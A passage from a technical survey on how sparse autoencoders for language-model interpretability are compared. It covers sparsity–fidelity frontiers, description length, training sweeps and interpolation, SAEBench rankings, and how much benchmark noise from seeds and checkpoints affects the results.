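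Mencattini and colleagues prove that a stricter limit on $P$ can never lower the smallest L0 achievable at a given error, which is true of any added requirement because it can only remove candidates. A second result, for a simplified model with perpendicular concepts, is more informative. Whenever the best SAE at a given L0 mixes concepts, any SAE that keeps them apart and reconstructs as well must have a higher L0. For example, two concepts that always occur together, on 30% of inputs, add 0.6 to L0 if they have separate latents and 0.3 if they share one. A design may therefore look worse on the standard plot because it keeps concepts apart. The drawback of $P$ as an axis is that measuring it requires the true concepts, which nobody has for a real language model.

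### Description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose replacing L0 with description length, the number of bits needed to send an activation to someone who already has the decoder. The sender has to name the active latents and give the value of each. With $D$ latents in the dictionary and $B$ bits per value, the length is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

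This bound overstates the number of bits needed to name the latents, because it also counts the bits that specify their order. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact number of bits needed to name $k$ latents out of $D$, which is $\log_2 \binom{D}{k}$.

Suppose two SAEs reconstruct equally well. One has 65,536 latents with 20 active, and the other has 4,096 latents with 24 active.

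| | Wide SAE | Narrow SAE |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 20 | 24 |
| Bits to name the active latents | 259 | 209 |
| Total with 5 bits per value | 359 | 329 |
| Total with 7 bits per value | 399 | 377 |
| Total with 16 bits per value | 579 | 593 |

The wide SAE has the lower L0, but the narrow one has the shorter description unless each value takes more than about 12.5 bits. Above that, the narrow SAE's four extra values take more bits than it saves on names.

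The number of bits per value should be measured. Ayonrinde and colleagues set the largest acceptable error, then round the values more and more coarsely until the error exceeds it. About 5 bits per value were enough for their SAEs on images of handwritten digits, and they assumed 7 for GPT-2. The narrow SAE does better with either number of bits.

Description length can also discourage needless splitting of latents. Suppose concepts A and B each occur on half of all inputs, independently. An SAE with one latent for each has an L0 of 1. An SAE with separate latents for "A only", "B only" and "both" has an L0 of 0.75, so it looks better on the standard plot. But if each latent is either on or off and is encoded separately with an optimal code, the two-latent version takes 2 bits and the three-latent version takes 2.43. The result reverses if A and B usually occur together. If both are present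 on 45% of inputs and each occurs alone on 5%, the three-latent version takes 1.57 bits, while the two-latent version still takes 2.

On the digit images, Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs with equal error and found that those with the shortest descriptions had latents resembling pen strokes. Sparser, wider SAEs had latents resembling whole digits, while denser, narrower ones had latents resembling small fragments. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small dataset, and the judgement that strokes are the better explanation was made by looking at pictures.

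A short description can also be unreadable, as a compressed file is, so Ayonrinde and colleagues separately require that a person can understand each latent without reference to the others. Fel and colleagues' method shortens the description by grouping latents that switch on together into blocks, so that one name covers a whole block. Naming 24 active latents out of 30,000 takes 278 bits, but naming 8 active blocks out of 10,000, each with three latents, takes only 91. Experiments with readers would be needed to find out whether people understand a three-dimensional block more easily than three separate latents.

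### An SAE of unlimited width

The infinitely wide SAE described earlier would sit in the best corner of the standard plot, with one active latent and no reconstruction error. In two dimensions, 360 latents spaced one degree apart nearly achieve this. Every activation lies within half a degree of some latent's direction, so that latent alone reconstructs it with an error below 0.01% of its squared length. Adding directions makes the error as small as we like, but knowing which latent is active then gives us only the activation's direction, which we already had.

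Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, so the number of latents required is far too large to build. Gao and colleagues note that, with their method of setting the initial weights, an infinitely wide TopK SAE would be optimal before training, so it would get a perfect score without having learned anything from the model.

Description length penalises a dictionary that gives every possible input its own latent, though by less than Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate. Their example for GPT-2 has one latent for each possible sequence of 128 tokens, or 50,257¹²⁸ latents. Specifying which latent is active takes 1,999 bits, and its value takes 7. Their total of 13,993 bits is the product of these numbers, but their formula adds them, which gives 2,006. A real SAE with 65 active latents out of 25,000 takes 1,405 bits. However, it explains only 93% of the variance, and encoding the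 remaining 7% could take up much of the difference.

The result depends on whether the description length includes the bits needed to specify the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave them out because they become negligible when a fixed dictionary is used on enough data. Fel and colleagues include them, divided by the number of tokens, along with the bits needed to correct the remaining error. If every token has its own latent, the dictionary adds one direction with 768 entries per token. At 7 bits per entry, that is 5,376 bits, as many as it takes to send the activation without an SAE.

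The limiting case shows that L0 and fidelity cannot define a good explanation, but gains on them at ordinary widths can still be useful. Gao and colleagues found that wider SAEs also generally had latents that matched known concepts better and were easier to describe with simple rules.

### Width and training compute as hidden axes

At realistic sizes, extra width still improves an SAE's position on the plot. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for error as a function of width and L0 to their GPT-4 SAEs. According to the formula, widening an SAE from 32,768 to 131,072 latents at an L0 of 32 lowers the normalised squared error from about 0.47 to 0.42, as does raising L0 to about 80 at the original width. Comparing a wide SAE of one design with a narrow SAE of another therefore gives only weak evidence about the designs.

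Wider SAEs also take more compute to train. In the GPT-4 experiments, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as width to the power 0.65, so an SAE four times as wide needed about 2.5 times as many tokens. Each token also takes about four times as much compute, so training the wider SAE takes around ten times as much in total.

Comparing SAEs at equal width can favour a different design than comparing them at equal compute. A Gated SAE takes up to 50% more compute per training step than a ReLU SAE of the same width. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore gave the ReLU SAEs 50% more latents, which made the test harder for their own Gated SAEs than equal widths would have, and the Gated SAEs still had the better frontier. Equal compute suits someone deciding which SAE to train, while equal width suits someone who must label and store the finished dictionary.

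Width can also be a misleading axis, because it includes dead latents, which never fire. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no steps to prevent this, so two SAEs with the same stated width can have very different numbers of working latents.

### Choosing axes from a purpose

Adding each missing quantity as another axis would leave few methods dominated and would not show which quantities matter. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue for starting from the purpose instead, with evaluations built around a stated task and user. They would test whether sparsity or stability improves people's performance on that task instead of assuming that it does.

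They support this with a small survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% of whom said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. They also used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability and found that 77% proposed new methods, while only 11% included a study with users.

Zhang and Wang derive five criteria, intended as a general set of axes, from one purpose. They want the latents to be "atomic interpretable units", meaning basic parts that a person can meaningfully attribute a model's behaviour to and intervene on.

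| Criterion | Requirement | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | No two latents stand for the same concept | Similarity of decoder directions |
| Completeness | Every concept has a latent | Fidelity |
| Monosemanticity | No latent stands for several concepts | How well a description predicts a latent's activations |
| No dead units | Every latent stands for something | How often each latent fires |
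| Sparsity | Few latents are active on an input | L0 or effective sparsity |

The first four together describe a one-to-one match between concepts and latents. Zhang and Wang derive sparsity separately because, even with a perfect match, thousands of latents could be active at once, and nobody could read an explanation with thousands of terms.

### Do the five criteria follow from the purpose?

Monosemanticity has the most direct justification. If a latent fires for both Socrates and Los Angeles, a reader who attributes an answer to that latent cannot tell which of the two mattered. Completeness is also justified if the purpose is to explain any behaviour the model might show, since a missing concept could be the cause. Someone who only wants to detect toxic text does not need completeness, because a few good latents are enough.

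The case for non-redundancy is weaker. Two latents for "colour" split the concept's contribution between them, so each looks less important than the concept is, and suppressing one may leave the other active. But a user who knows about the duplicates can add their contributions and suppress both, so the harm comes mostly from duplicates that nobody has noticed.

The ban on dead units does not follow. Adding 1,000 latents that never fire to an SAE that meets all five criteria would not change any reconstruction, or any attribution or intervention on an active latent. Dead latents do waste memory and training compute, so efficiency is still a good reason to avoid them.

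Sparsity matters because people can only examine a limited number of latents, but L0, the number of active latents, may be the wrong way to measure it. A reader can cope with 1,000 active latents if ten of them account for nearly all of the behaviour. The number of latents needed to explain the behaviour is therefore a better measure for this purpose. It may differ even from effective sparsity, because a strongly active latent can have little influence on the output.

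Zhang and Wang begin by asking for explanations that are faithful to the model's internal computation, but none of the five criteria tests for this. They acknowledge that the criteria are necessary but not sufficient for causal use, which also depends on how later layers use the latents. A dictionary could match a sensible list of human concepts one to one and reconstruct every activation even if the model computed its answers with different directions.

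A one-to-one match also requires an agreed list of concepts. One user may want a single latent for "colour" and another may want separate latents for red and crimson, so the same SAE could be complete for the first user but not the second. Zhang and Wang accept that the level of detail has to be fixed first. Their criteria are therefore best read as a checklist for explaining a model's behaviour in general, and users with narrower aims can drop items from it.

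Fel and colleagues show how the intended use can set a minimum on one axis. They rounded the activations of the image model DINOv3 to degrade them, then measured performance on three tasks. Performance on image classification and segmentation hardly dropped until explained variance fell to about 0.8, but depth estimation needed about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. They then fixed fidelity at these minimums and compared methods by description length.

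This approach gives the fidelity axis a meaning that a user can check, but the floors may not carry over exactly to SAEs. Rounding slightly disturbs every entry of an activation, whereas an SAE may drop one concept completely, so the two can do very different damage at the same explained variance. The approach also needs a task to measure. An auditor searching for an unknown behaviour cannot set a floor this way, because nobody yet knows which part of the activation to preserve.

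## How is a frontier estimated from a limited number of trained models?

A design's true frontier consists of the best SAE it could produce at each L0. Nobody can train enough SAEs to find it, so researchers train a handful at different sparsity levels and estimate the frontier from the results. The estimate depends on which settings they try, how well they train each design, and how they treat the gaps between results.

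### The training sweep

Researchers first choose a language model, layer, training text and dictionary width to use for every design. They then train each design several times, changing only the sparsity setting. Finally, they run each SAE on text held out from training and plot its average L0 and fidelity as one point.

For *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs, covering seven designs, three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and one layer in each of two small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. For each combination, they aimed at L0s of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640, so even a suite of this size has only about six points per design for a given model and width. Every SAE trained on the same 500 million tokens, in the same order and with the same learning rate. They measured L0 on 32,000 sequences of 128 tokens, and loss recovered on 3,200 sequences.

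### Why some designs miss their targets

A researcher sets L0 almost directly in a TopK SAE by choosing *k*, but in designs with a sparsity penalty, they set $\lambda$ and measure the resulting L0 after training. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) gives a small example using SAEs with 128 latents trained on a toy model.

| Setting | L0 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 |
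| L1 penalty, λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 |

Each step roughly triples the penalty, but L0 falls by 27%, then 26%, then 44%. Someone who wanted an L0 of exactly 13 would have to guess a penalty, train an SAE and try again if it missed. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty-trained SAEs may miss their L0 targets. The L0s in their suite run up to about 1,000, although the highest target was 640.

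These misses can distort any average over a range of L0. Suppose two designs have the same frontier, on which unexplained variance is 0.24 at an L0 of 40 and falls by 0.06 each time L0 doubles. The TopK SAEs have L0s of 40, 80 and 160, so their unexplained variance is 0.24, 0.18 and 0.12. The penalty SAEs have L0s of 35, 90 and 180. If we average all results with an L0 between 40 and 200, the TopK design averages 0.18 and the penalty design 0.14. The penalty design's average is lower because its sparsest SAE falls just outside the range and its other two are slightly denser than their TopK counterparts. Karvonen and colleagues average over this range in one of their plots, and warn readers to use it for studying the effect of width and not for comparing designs.

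One solution is to adjust the sparsity penalty during training so that the SAE reaches a chosen L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a controller that does this for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs.

Another approach is to accept models whose L0 is close to the target. For designs whose L0 depends on a penalty, *Beyond SAEs* considers every setting within 15% of the target L0 and keeps the one with the best combined score, which includes the share of usable latents. On the frontier in our example, unexplained variance differs by about 0.026 between the two ends of such a window, so the window alone could give one design a small lead. The rule also picks the best of several settings for a penalty design at each target, while a TopK SAE has only one.

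### Filling the gaps between points

Researchers can compare designs at the same L0 by interpolating, which means estimating a design's fidelity at an L0 between those of two SAEs they trained. In the toy experiment, a straight line between the two nearest L1 results gives an error of about 0.0032 at TopK's L0 of 12.9. TopK's error is about a tenth of that, so it would be lower than L1's under any sensible interpolation.

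When designs are closer, the interpolation method can determine the result. Suppose a design has an unexplained variance of 0.24 at an L0 of 40 and 0.12 at an L0 of 160, and we want to estimate its unexplained variance at 80.

| Method | Estimate at an L0 of 80 |
|---|---|
| Use the best trained SAE with an L0 of 80 or less | 0.24 |
| Straight line, with L0 on a linear scale | 0.20 |
| Straight line, with L0 on a logarithmic scale | 0.18 |

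A rival SAE with an unexplained variance of 0.19 at that L0 would win by the first two methods and lose by the third. The first method counts only SAEs that have been trained, as does hypervolume. The linear estimate can be achieved by using the sparser SAE on a random two-thirds of tokens and the denser one on the rest, which gives an average L0 of 80 and an unexplained variance of 0.20 but leaves the user with two dictionaries to interpret. The logarithmic estimate is often closer to the smooth curve that more training runs would produce, but it is a guess until someone trains an SAE at that L0.

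Interpolation works only between the L0s of trained SAEs. If one design covers L0s from 20 to 320 and another from 50 to 500, they can be compared only from 50 to 320. Extending either curve beyond its measured points would assume the shape that the experiment was supposed to measure. Karvonen and colleagues advise anyone proposing a new design to train several SAEs with L0s between 20 and 200, along with directly comparable baselines.

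### The *SAEBench* ranking

Among the widest SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the ranking on fidelity below an L0 of 100 was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU, from best to worst. (P-anneal SAEs are trained with an L1 penalty that gradually changes to behave more like an L0 penalty.) Most of the gaps closed between an L0 of 100 and 500, where only P-anneal and ReLU still had lower fidelity than the others.

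ReLU's last place is the most certain part of this ranking, since three earlier studies also found that it did worse than newer designs. The order of designs with similar results is less certain. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs with 131,000 latents at nine sites in the larger Gemma 2 9B. JumpReLU did at least as well as TopK at any given L0, and often slightly better, whereas in *SAEBench* it came just behind. The two studies differ in model, width and training details, and any of these differences could have reversed the order of two nearly equal designs.

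### Unequal tuning and training

Poor training can also distort a design's ranking. In the first version of *SAEBench*, from December 2024, ReLU SAEs appeared to have less feature absorption than newer designs. Karvonen and colleagues then switched to a better training recipe for ReLU SAEs and found that these SAEs had the most absorption of all. They believe the earlier result came from a large share of dead latents.

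Researchers usually know their own design best and may spend more effort on it, for example by trying more settings. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists six settings for TopK SAEs, five for SAEs with an L1 penalty and twelve for its own elastic-net design, which has two penalties to vary. The TopK settings are different values of *k*, so there is one SAE at each L0. The elastic-net settings may put several SAEs near the same L0, and only the best of them counts toward the frontier.

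Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same learning rate for every design, but that rate may suit some designs better than others. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) varies both the learning rate and the penalty, which takes 24 combinations for each setting. A reasonable compromise is to give every design the same number of tuning runs and let researchers use them on whatever matters most for that design.

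The length of training matters too. Karvonen and colleagues found that most of the improvement in many of their metrics came in the first 50 million tokens, a tenth of the full run, with slow improvement afterward. A design that leads at 50 million tokens may only have learned faster and may not lead at the end. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a change to how SAEs are trained, addresses this by testing its method at both lengths. It reports better fidelity than standard training after 50 million tokens, at three widths and four levels of sparsity. It also finds that the method still beats the finished *SAEBench* SAEs when training is extended to 500 million tokens.

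Comparing against another group's finished SAEs saves a great deal of computation, but those SAEs may differ in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues caution that their comparison with Google's earlier Gemma Scope SAEs was not like for like, because the training text, its length and the number of tokens all differed. Within their own suite, they trained every SAE on the same number of tokens rather than with the same amount of computation, which favours the wider SAEs.

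### Choosing the winners on the test data

A frontier will look too good if researchers use the same data to select its members and to report their scores. Every measured score contains some error, and results with favourable errors are more likely to be undominated.

*Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in ordinary machine learning, where researchers choose a model's settings on a validation set and report results on a separate test set. Some settings on the validation frontier turn out to be dominated on the test set. Karl and colleagues drop these settings in the last step of their procedure, which finds the undominated set on test data. Feurer and colleagues object that a user relying on the validation frontier might have picked one of the dropped settings, so the new frontier overstates what that user would get. A method could also raise its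 score by returning as many settings as possible, since the test data would then be used to select the best ones.

They instead take the settings on the validation frontier and compute two hypervolumes from the test scores. The optimistic one uses only settings that no other setting dominates on the test set, and the pessimistic one uses only settings that dominate no other. In one experiment, they tuned a random forest and a linear model to classify credit risk, measuring precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that are flagged).

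| Hypervolume | 200 settings tried | 500 settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, validation | 0.643 | 0.656 |
| Random forest, test (pessimistic to optimistic) | 0.606 to 0.627 | 0.572 to 0.638 |
| Linear model, validation | 0.633 | 0.634 |
| Linear model, test (pessimistic to optimistic) | 0.586 to 0.599 | 0.564 to 0.592 |

After 200 settings, even the random forest's pessimistic value is better than the linear model's optimistic one, so the random forest wins. After 500, the ranges overlap and the comparison is undecided, even though the random forest's lead on the validation set has grown. The extra search found settings that scored better on the validation set, but some of them scored worse on the test set.

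The choice of test text causes less error for SAEs, because Karvonen and colleagues measured loss recovered on about 410,000 tokens, while the credit experiment's test set held only about 200 people. The greater risk for SAEs is the bias that arises when researchers try many learning rates or random seeds and plot only the best SAE at each L0. Testing that SAE on new text would not remove the bias, because an SAE from a lucky training run will do well on any text. To find out how well the design usually performs, researchers would have to retrain it at the winning setting with new seeds.

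### AdaptiveK and the claim to go beyond the frontier

Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) claim that their design, AdaptiveK, "transcends traditional Pareto Frontier". It uses more latents on complicated text. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini rate the complexity of 250,000 passages from 0 to 10, then trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the activation at a passage's last token. A formula converts the prediction into *k*, the number of latents used, which can be between 20 and 320. On the Gemma-2-2B test set, *k* ranged from 96 to 291 and averaged 214. In plots for eight language models, AdaptiveK reconstructed activations better than seven baselines at similar L0.

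No result can literally lie beyond the frontier, because a new result that dominates the old ones becomes part of it. The plots can show only that AdaptiveK dominates the baselines with a similar L0. Some baselines with more than ten times its L0 matched or beat its fidelity. These cases are ordinary examples of the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity, though Yao and colleagues dismiss them as violations of it. Those SAEs may belong on the joint frontier too.

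A more serious problem is how short the training was. AdaptiveK and its baselines trained on 250,000 activations, one from each passage, while the *SAEBench* SAEs trained on 2,000 times as many. At 2,048 activations per batch, 250,000 activations give about 122 updates, whereas the learning rate warmup alone took 1,000 updates in *SAEBench*. The baselines had the same data, so the comparison is fair for that amount of training, but it may mostly measure which design improves fastest at the very start. The baselines did not include JumpReLU, one of the stronger designs in *SAEBench*.

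The paper also reports explained variance as both 0.743 and 0.80 for what appears to be the same default setting on Gemma-2-2B. That difference is larger than the 0.046 gained by raising the average *k* from 214 to 415.

Yao and colleagues also compare AdaptiveK's feature absorption with that of the fully trained *SAEBench* SAEs, and present AdaptiveK's lower score as more impressive because it was trained on so little data. However, Karvonen and colleagues had observed that absorption increases with training, so the short training could explain part of the advantage. The experiments support the narrower claim that AdaptiveK reconstructs last-token activations better than seven other designs after very brief training.

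### One SAE for many levels of sparsity

Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, make a more modest claim and test it more convincingly. Their design, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single SAE to work at every *k* up to a maximum $K$. If $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstruction from only the $j$ largest latents, the loss is the average error over all values of $j$:

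$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \lVert x - \hat{x}_j \rVert_2^2$$

An ordinary TopK SAE minimises only the last term of this sum. Its strongest 20 latents may therefore give a poor reconstruction without the other 108.

The researchers trained one such SAE on Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and a $K$ of 128. They also trained separate TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at *k* values of 32, 64 and 128, and JumpReLU SAEs with several penalties. The single SAE matched or beat the explained variance of all of them at every level of sparsity up to 128. This is a hard test because each TopK baseline had to do well at only one L0. The extra terms slowed training only slightly, with each step taking 10.1 milliseconds, against 9.9 for a TopK SAE with equally optimised code.

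With this design, a user can choose *k* after training, so researchers can measure the frontier at any L0 up to 128 without interpolating. Ordinary TopK SAEs adapt less well. When Balagansky and colleagues ran SAEs trained at *k* = 128 with a smaller *k*, many more latents almost never fired. A fair TopK baseline therefore uses the best separately trained SAE at each L0, as their main plot does, rather than a single SAE with varying *k*.

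The result does not extend far past an L0 of 128. BatchTopK SAEs kept improving as L0 rose from 128 to 512, probably because their training already mixes different numbers of latents per token. Computing the HierarchicalTopK loss at only every 64th value of *k* made the SAE worse below 128 but better above it, so the range covered in training affects where the design does well.

The points on a frontier from one SAE also provide less independent evidence than points from separately trained SAEs would. They all come from the same dictionary, so one lucky training run could raise the whole curve. Balagansky and colleagues tested one language model and one dataset, and they note that the result may not carry over to others.

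## How much of a measured difference is noise?

Noise explains little of the difference between designs on the standard plot, but it can explain most of the difference between similar SAEs on other benchmark scores. It has three main sources. Reseed noise comes from evaluating the same SAE with a different random seed, which may change the examples used to train a probe or the latents chosen for testing. Training-run randomness comes from retraining the same design from new starting weights, which produces a different SAE. Checkpoint drift is the change in a score as training continues, so the result depends on which saved copy, or checkpoint, researchers evaluate.

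### False dominance

By the formula given earlier for random results, if two equally good designs are compared on two independent, noisy measures, noise alone will make one look better on both measures half the time.

Noise is less likely to put one design ahead across a whole frontier than at a single point. If researchers train two equally good designs, A and B, at the same six levels of sparsity, and the noise at each level is independent, A has the better fidelity at all six with probability 1/64. The probability that either design leads at all six is 1/32. But a benchmark of seven equally good designs has 21 pairs, so it would contain about 0.66 such false leads on average. False leads are also more likely if the noise is correlated across levels, as it is when a single HierarchicalTopK dictionary supplies all six points.

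Noise can also hide real dominance. If A is truly better at every level by one standard deviation of the measured difference, it leads at any one level 84% of the time but at all six only 35% of the time. In about two-thirds of experiments, then, the better design would fail to cover the worse one.

### Reseeding a fixed SAE

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured reseed noise in six of the *SAEBench* tests by evaluating the same SAE five times with different seeds. The SAE was one of Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, with about 65,000 latents. Since it never changed, all of the variation in the scores came from the tests.

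| Measure | Mean | Standard deviation | Relative spread | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
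| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The sae-probes test is a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. RAVEL, SCR and TPP all test whether researchers can change one concept through its latents without disturbing other concepts. For these tests, the number of latents is how many the researchers switch off.

The relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so it is large for TPP partly because the scores are close to zero. The last column is more useful. On TPP with 50 latents, a second SAE would need to score about 0.177, nearly twice the first one's 0.094, for a single evaluation of each to tell them apart.

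### The smallest reliable difference

The last column follows from a standard t-test. If one evaluation has variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between two independent evaluations has variance $2\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. If $\sigma$ is known, two equally good SAEs would differ by more than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.77\sigma$ only 5% of the time.

Chanin had to estimate $\sigma$ from five evaluations, which leaves four degrees of freedom. The multiplier of 1.96 therefore rises to 2.776, and the threshold becomes

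$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s,$$

where $s$ is the estimated standard deviation. For single-latent sparse probing, $s$ is 0.009, so the threshold is about 0.035. An SAE that scores 0.74 has not reliably beaten one that scores 0.72.

Averaging over several seeds lowers the threshold. With $S$ evaluations of each SAE, Chanin's formula is

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \times s\sqrt{2/S}.$$

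The reported values of roughly 1.6$s$ for three seeds and 1.0$s$ for five leave out the formula's factor of $\sqrt{2}$. The formula gives 2.27$s$ and 1.46$s$. For single-latent sparse probing, the threshold falls from 0.035 to 0.020 with three seeds and to 0.013 with five.

These thresholds are rules of thumb because the noise depends on the SAE. Chanin repeated the experiment on three other SAEs and says the standard deviations vary by up to about twofold, but some of his results vary much more. For SCR with 500 latents, the standard deviation was 0.060 on a GPT-2 SAE and 0.007 on a Llama SAE. Anyone who needs a precise threshold should reseed the SAEs they are comparing.

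The 5% error rate also applies to only one comparison at a time. Among seven equally good designs, about one of the 21 pairs would pass the threshold by chance on each measure. Requiring a reliable lead on two independent measures cuts the chance of false dominance for each pair from 1/2 to about 1/800, but many small, real advantages then go undetected.

### Noise that reseeding misses

Reseeding doesn't show how much a score depends on the choice of test material. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates these two kinds of noise for language models that answer benchmark questions. If $A(x, \epsilon)$ is a model's score on question $x$ with random seed $\epsilon$, then

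$$\text{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \text{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big].$$

The first term on the right is data noise, which comes from sampling a particular set of questions. The second is prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Rerunning the model on the same questions measures only prediction noise.

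In Wang's example, one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. Even if each model gave the same answers every time, so that reseeding didn't change its score, its score would vary across new sets of 100 questions with a standard deviation of about 5. A gap of two is therefore weak evidence about which model is better in general.

The same reasoning applies to SAEs. The original sparse probing test always uses the same five datasets, and SCR and TPP use two each. Chanin's thresholds can therefore show that one SAE is better on those datasets, but a claim about concepts in general needs a larger margin. The 113 datasets in sae-probes are a better sample of concepts.

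### Retraining the same design

To measure the randomness between training runs, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B. They differed only in how many nested sub-dictionaries the training loss sampled at each step, from one to four. He trained each variant with three random seeds, for 300 million tokens per run. Excluding the start of training, he had scores from nine checkpoints of each of the 12 runs, or 108 scores for each of 34 measures.

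He then calculated three variances for each measure: between the averages of the four variants (the signal a researcher wants), between training runs of the same variant, and between checkpoints of the same run. The table gives each as a share of their total.

| Measure | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| KL divergence | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
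| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Autointerp | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

Even pure noise gives a variant share above zero. Chanin simulated pure noise 5,000 times and found a share above 0.20 in fewer than one case in 1,000, so he used 0.20 as the threshold for a clear difference. Only seven of the 34 measures passed. Four were basic measures, such as explained variance and the fraction of latents that are not dead. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL disentangle.

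The simulation was too lenient on some measures because it drew all 108 scores independently, whereas the nine checkpoints of a run share the noise from its training seed. If training seeds were the only source of noise, four identical variants would typically have a variant share of around a quarter, because averaging three runs only cuts the variance to a third.

A standard analysis of variance avoids this problem by treating each run as one observation. It divides three times the variant share by the training-seed share, and by chance this ratio exceeds 4.07 only one time in 20. RAVEL disentangle has a ratio of about 3, so its result could plausibly be luck. Single-latent sae-probes and KL divergence are both well above 4.07, although KL divergence fell short of Chanin's threshold. KL divergence's large checkpoint share probably includes real improvement during training, which, as Chanin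 notes, makes the variant share look smaller.

### Which variant wins?

If a researcher trained each variant only once, which one scored best would often depend on luck. On nine of the 34 measures, a different variant scored best with each of the three training seeds. These measures included single-latent sparse probing, and SCR and TPP at their usual setting of 10 latents.

Chanin cautions that this count is no higher than chance would produce. If each seed picked one of four variants at random, all three seeds would pick different variants with probability 24/64, or on about 13 of the 34 measures. All three would pick the same one with probability 1/16, or on about two measures. They actually agreed on nine, so some of the measures do detect even these small design changes, although several of the nine are closely related.

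Explained variance and squared error gave the most stable results, ranking all four variants in the same order with every seed. The fidelity axis of the standard plot was therefore highly repeatable in this experiment, although repeatability does not show that it measures the right thing.

### Drift between checkpoints

Chanin also trained four SAEs that differed much more: a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE with an average of 50 active latents, and one of each with an average of 100. He trained them for 1.5 billion tokens and saved 28 checkpoints of each. For every measure, he divided the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by the jitter of each SAE's scores around their own smooth trend.

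This ratio was about 14 for squared error and explained variance, 10 for KL divergence, and between 5 and 7 for sae-probes. It was only 1.8 for autointerp, and 1.0 or less for two of the three RAVEL scores. When the ratio is near 1, choosing a winner from one checkpoint is close to choosing at random.

Some scores also got worse during training. TPP with 50 or more latents fell on all four SAEs. SCR with 10 latents fell on both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Both SCR declines exceed the reseed threshold of 0.031, so training for another billion tokens could reverse a comparison that looked reliable. More seeds would not fix this, because the decline is systematic.

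Checkpoints from a single training run can be used to estimate noise without extra training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 language models with a billion parameters, varying the starting weights in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between models with different starting weights also varied more between the final checkpoints of a single run ($R^2$ = 0.82), and the result was similar for data order ($R^2$ = 0.86). They therefore use the spread of scores across the final checkpoints as their measure of noise.

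This shortcut looks risky for SAEs. In Chanin's Matryoshka experiment, training seeds contributed three times as much variance as checkpoints did to single-latent sparse probing scores, but only a sixth as much as checkpoints did to TPP scores with 10 latents. A researcher who looked only at checkpoints would think the sparse probing score was far more reliable than it is.

### Agreement between measures

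If one SAE scores better than another on several measures, the difference is less likely to be noise. Chanin checked how closely measures agree using rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the SAEs identically and averages 0 if their rankings are unrelated. He excluded measures whose jitter exceeded their signal. The average correlation was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones. Among the similar SAEs, even the one-latent and ten-latent versions of the same sparse probing test had a correlation of −0.4.

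The low figure may mean that the measures capture different qualities, in which case their disagreement is useful information about trade-offs. It may also mean that they capture the same quality, but with so much noise that their rankings come out unrelated. Chanin's figure for the similar SAEs comes from one training seed per variant, so it can't settle which explanation is right. Either way, the choice of benchmark largely determines which of two similar SAEs scores better.

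### Repeated seeds

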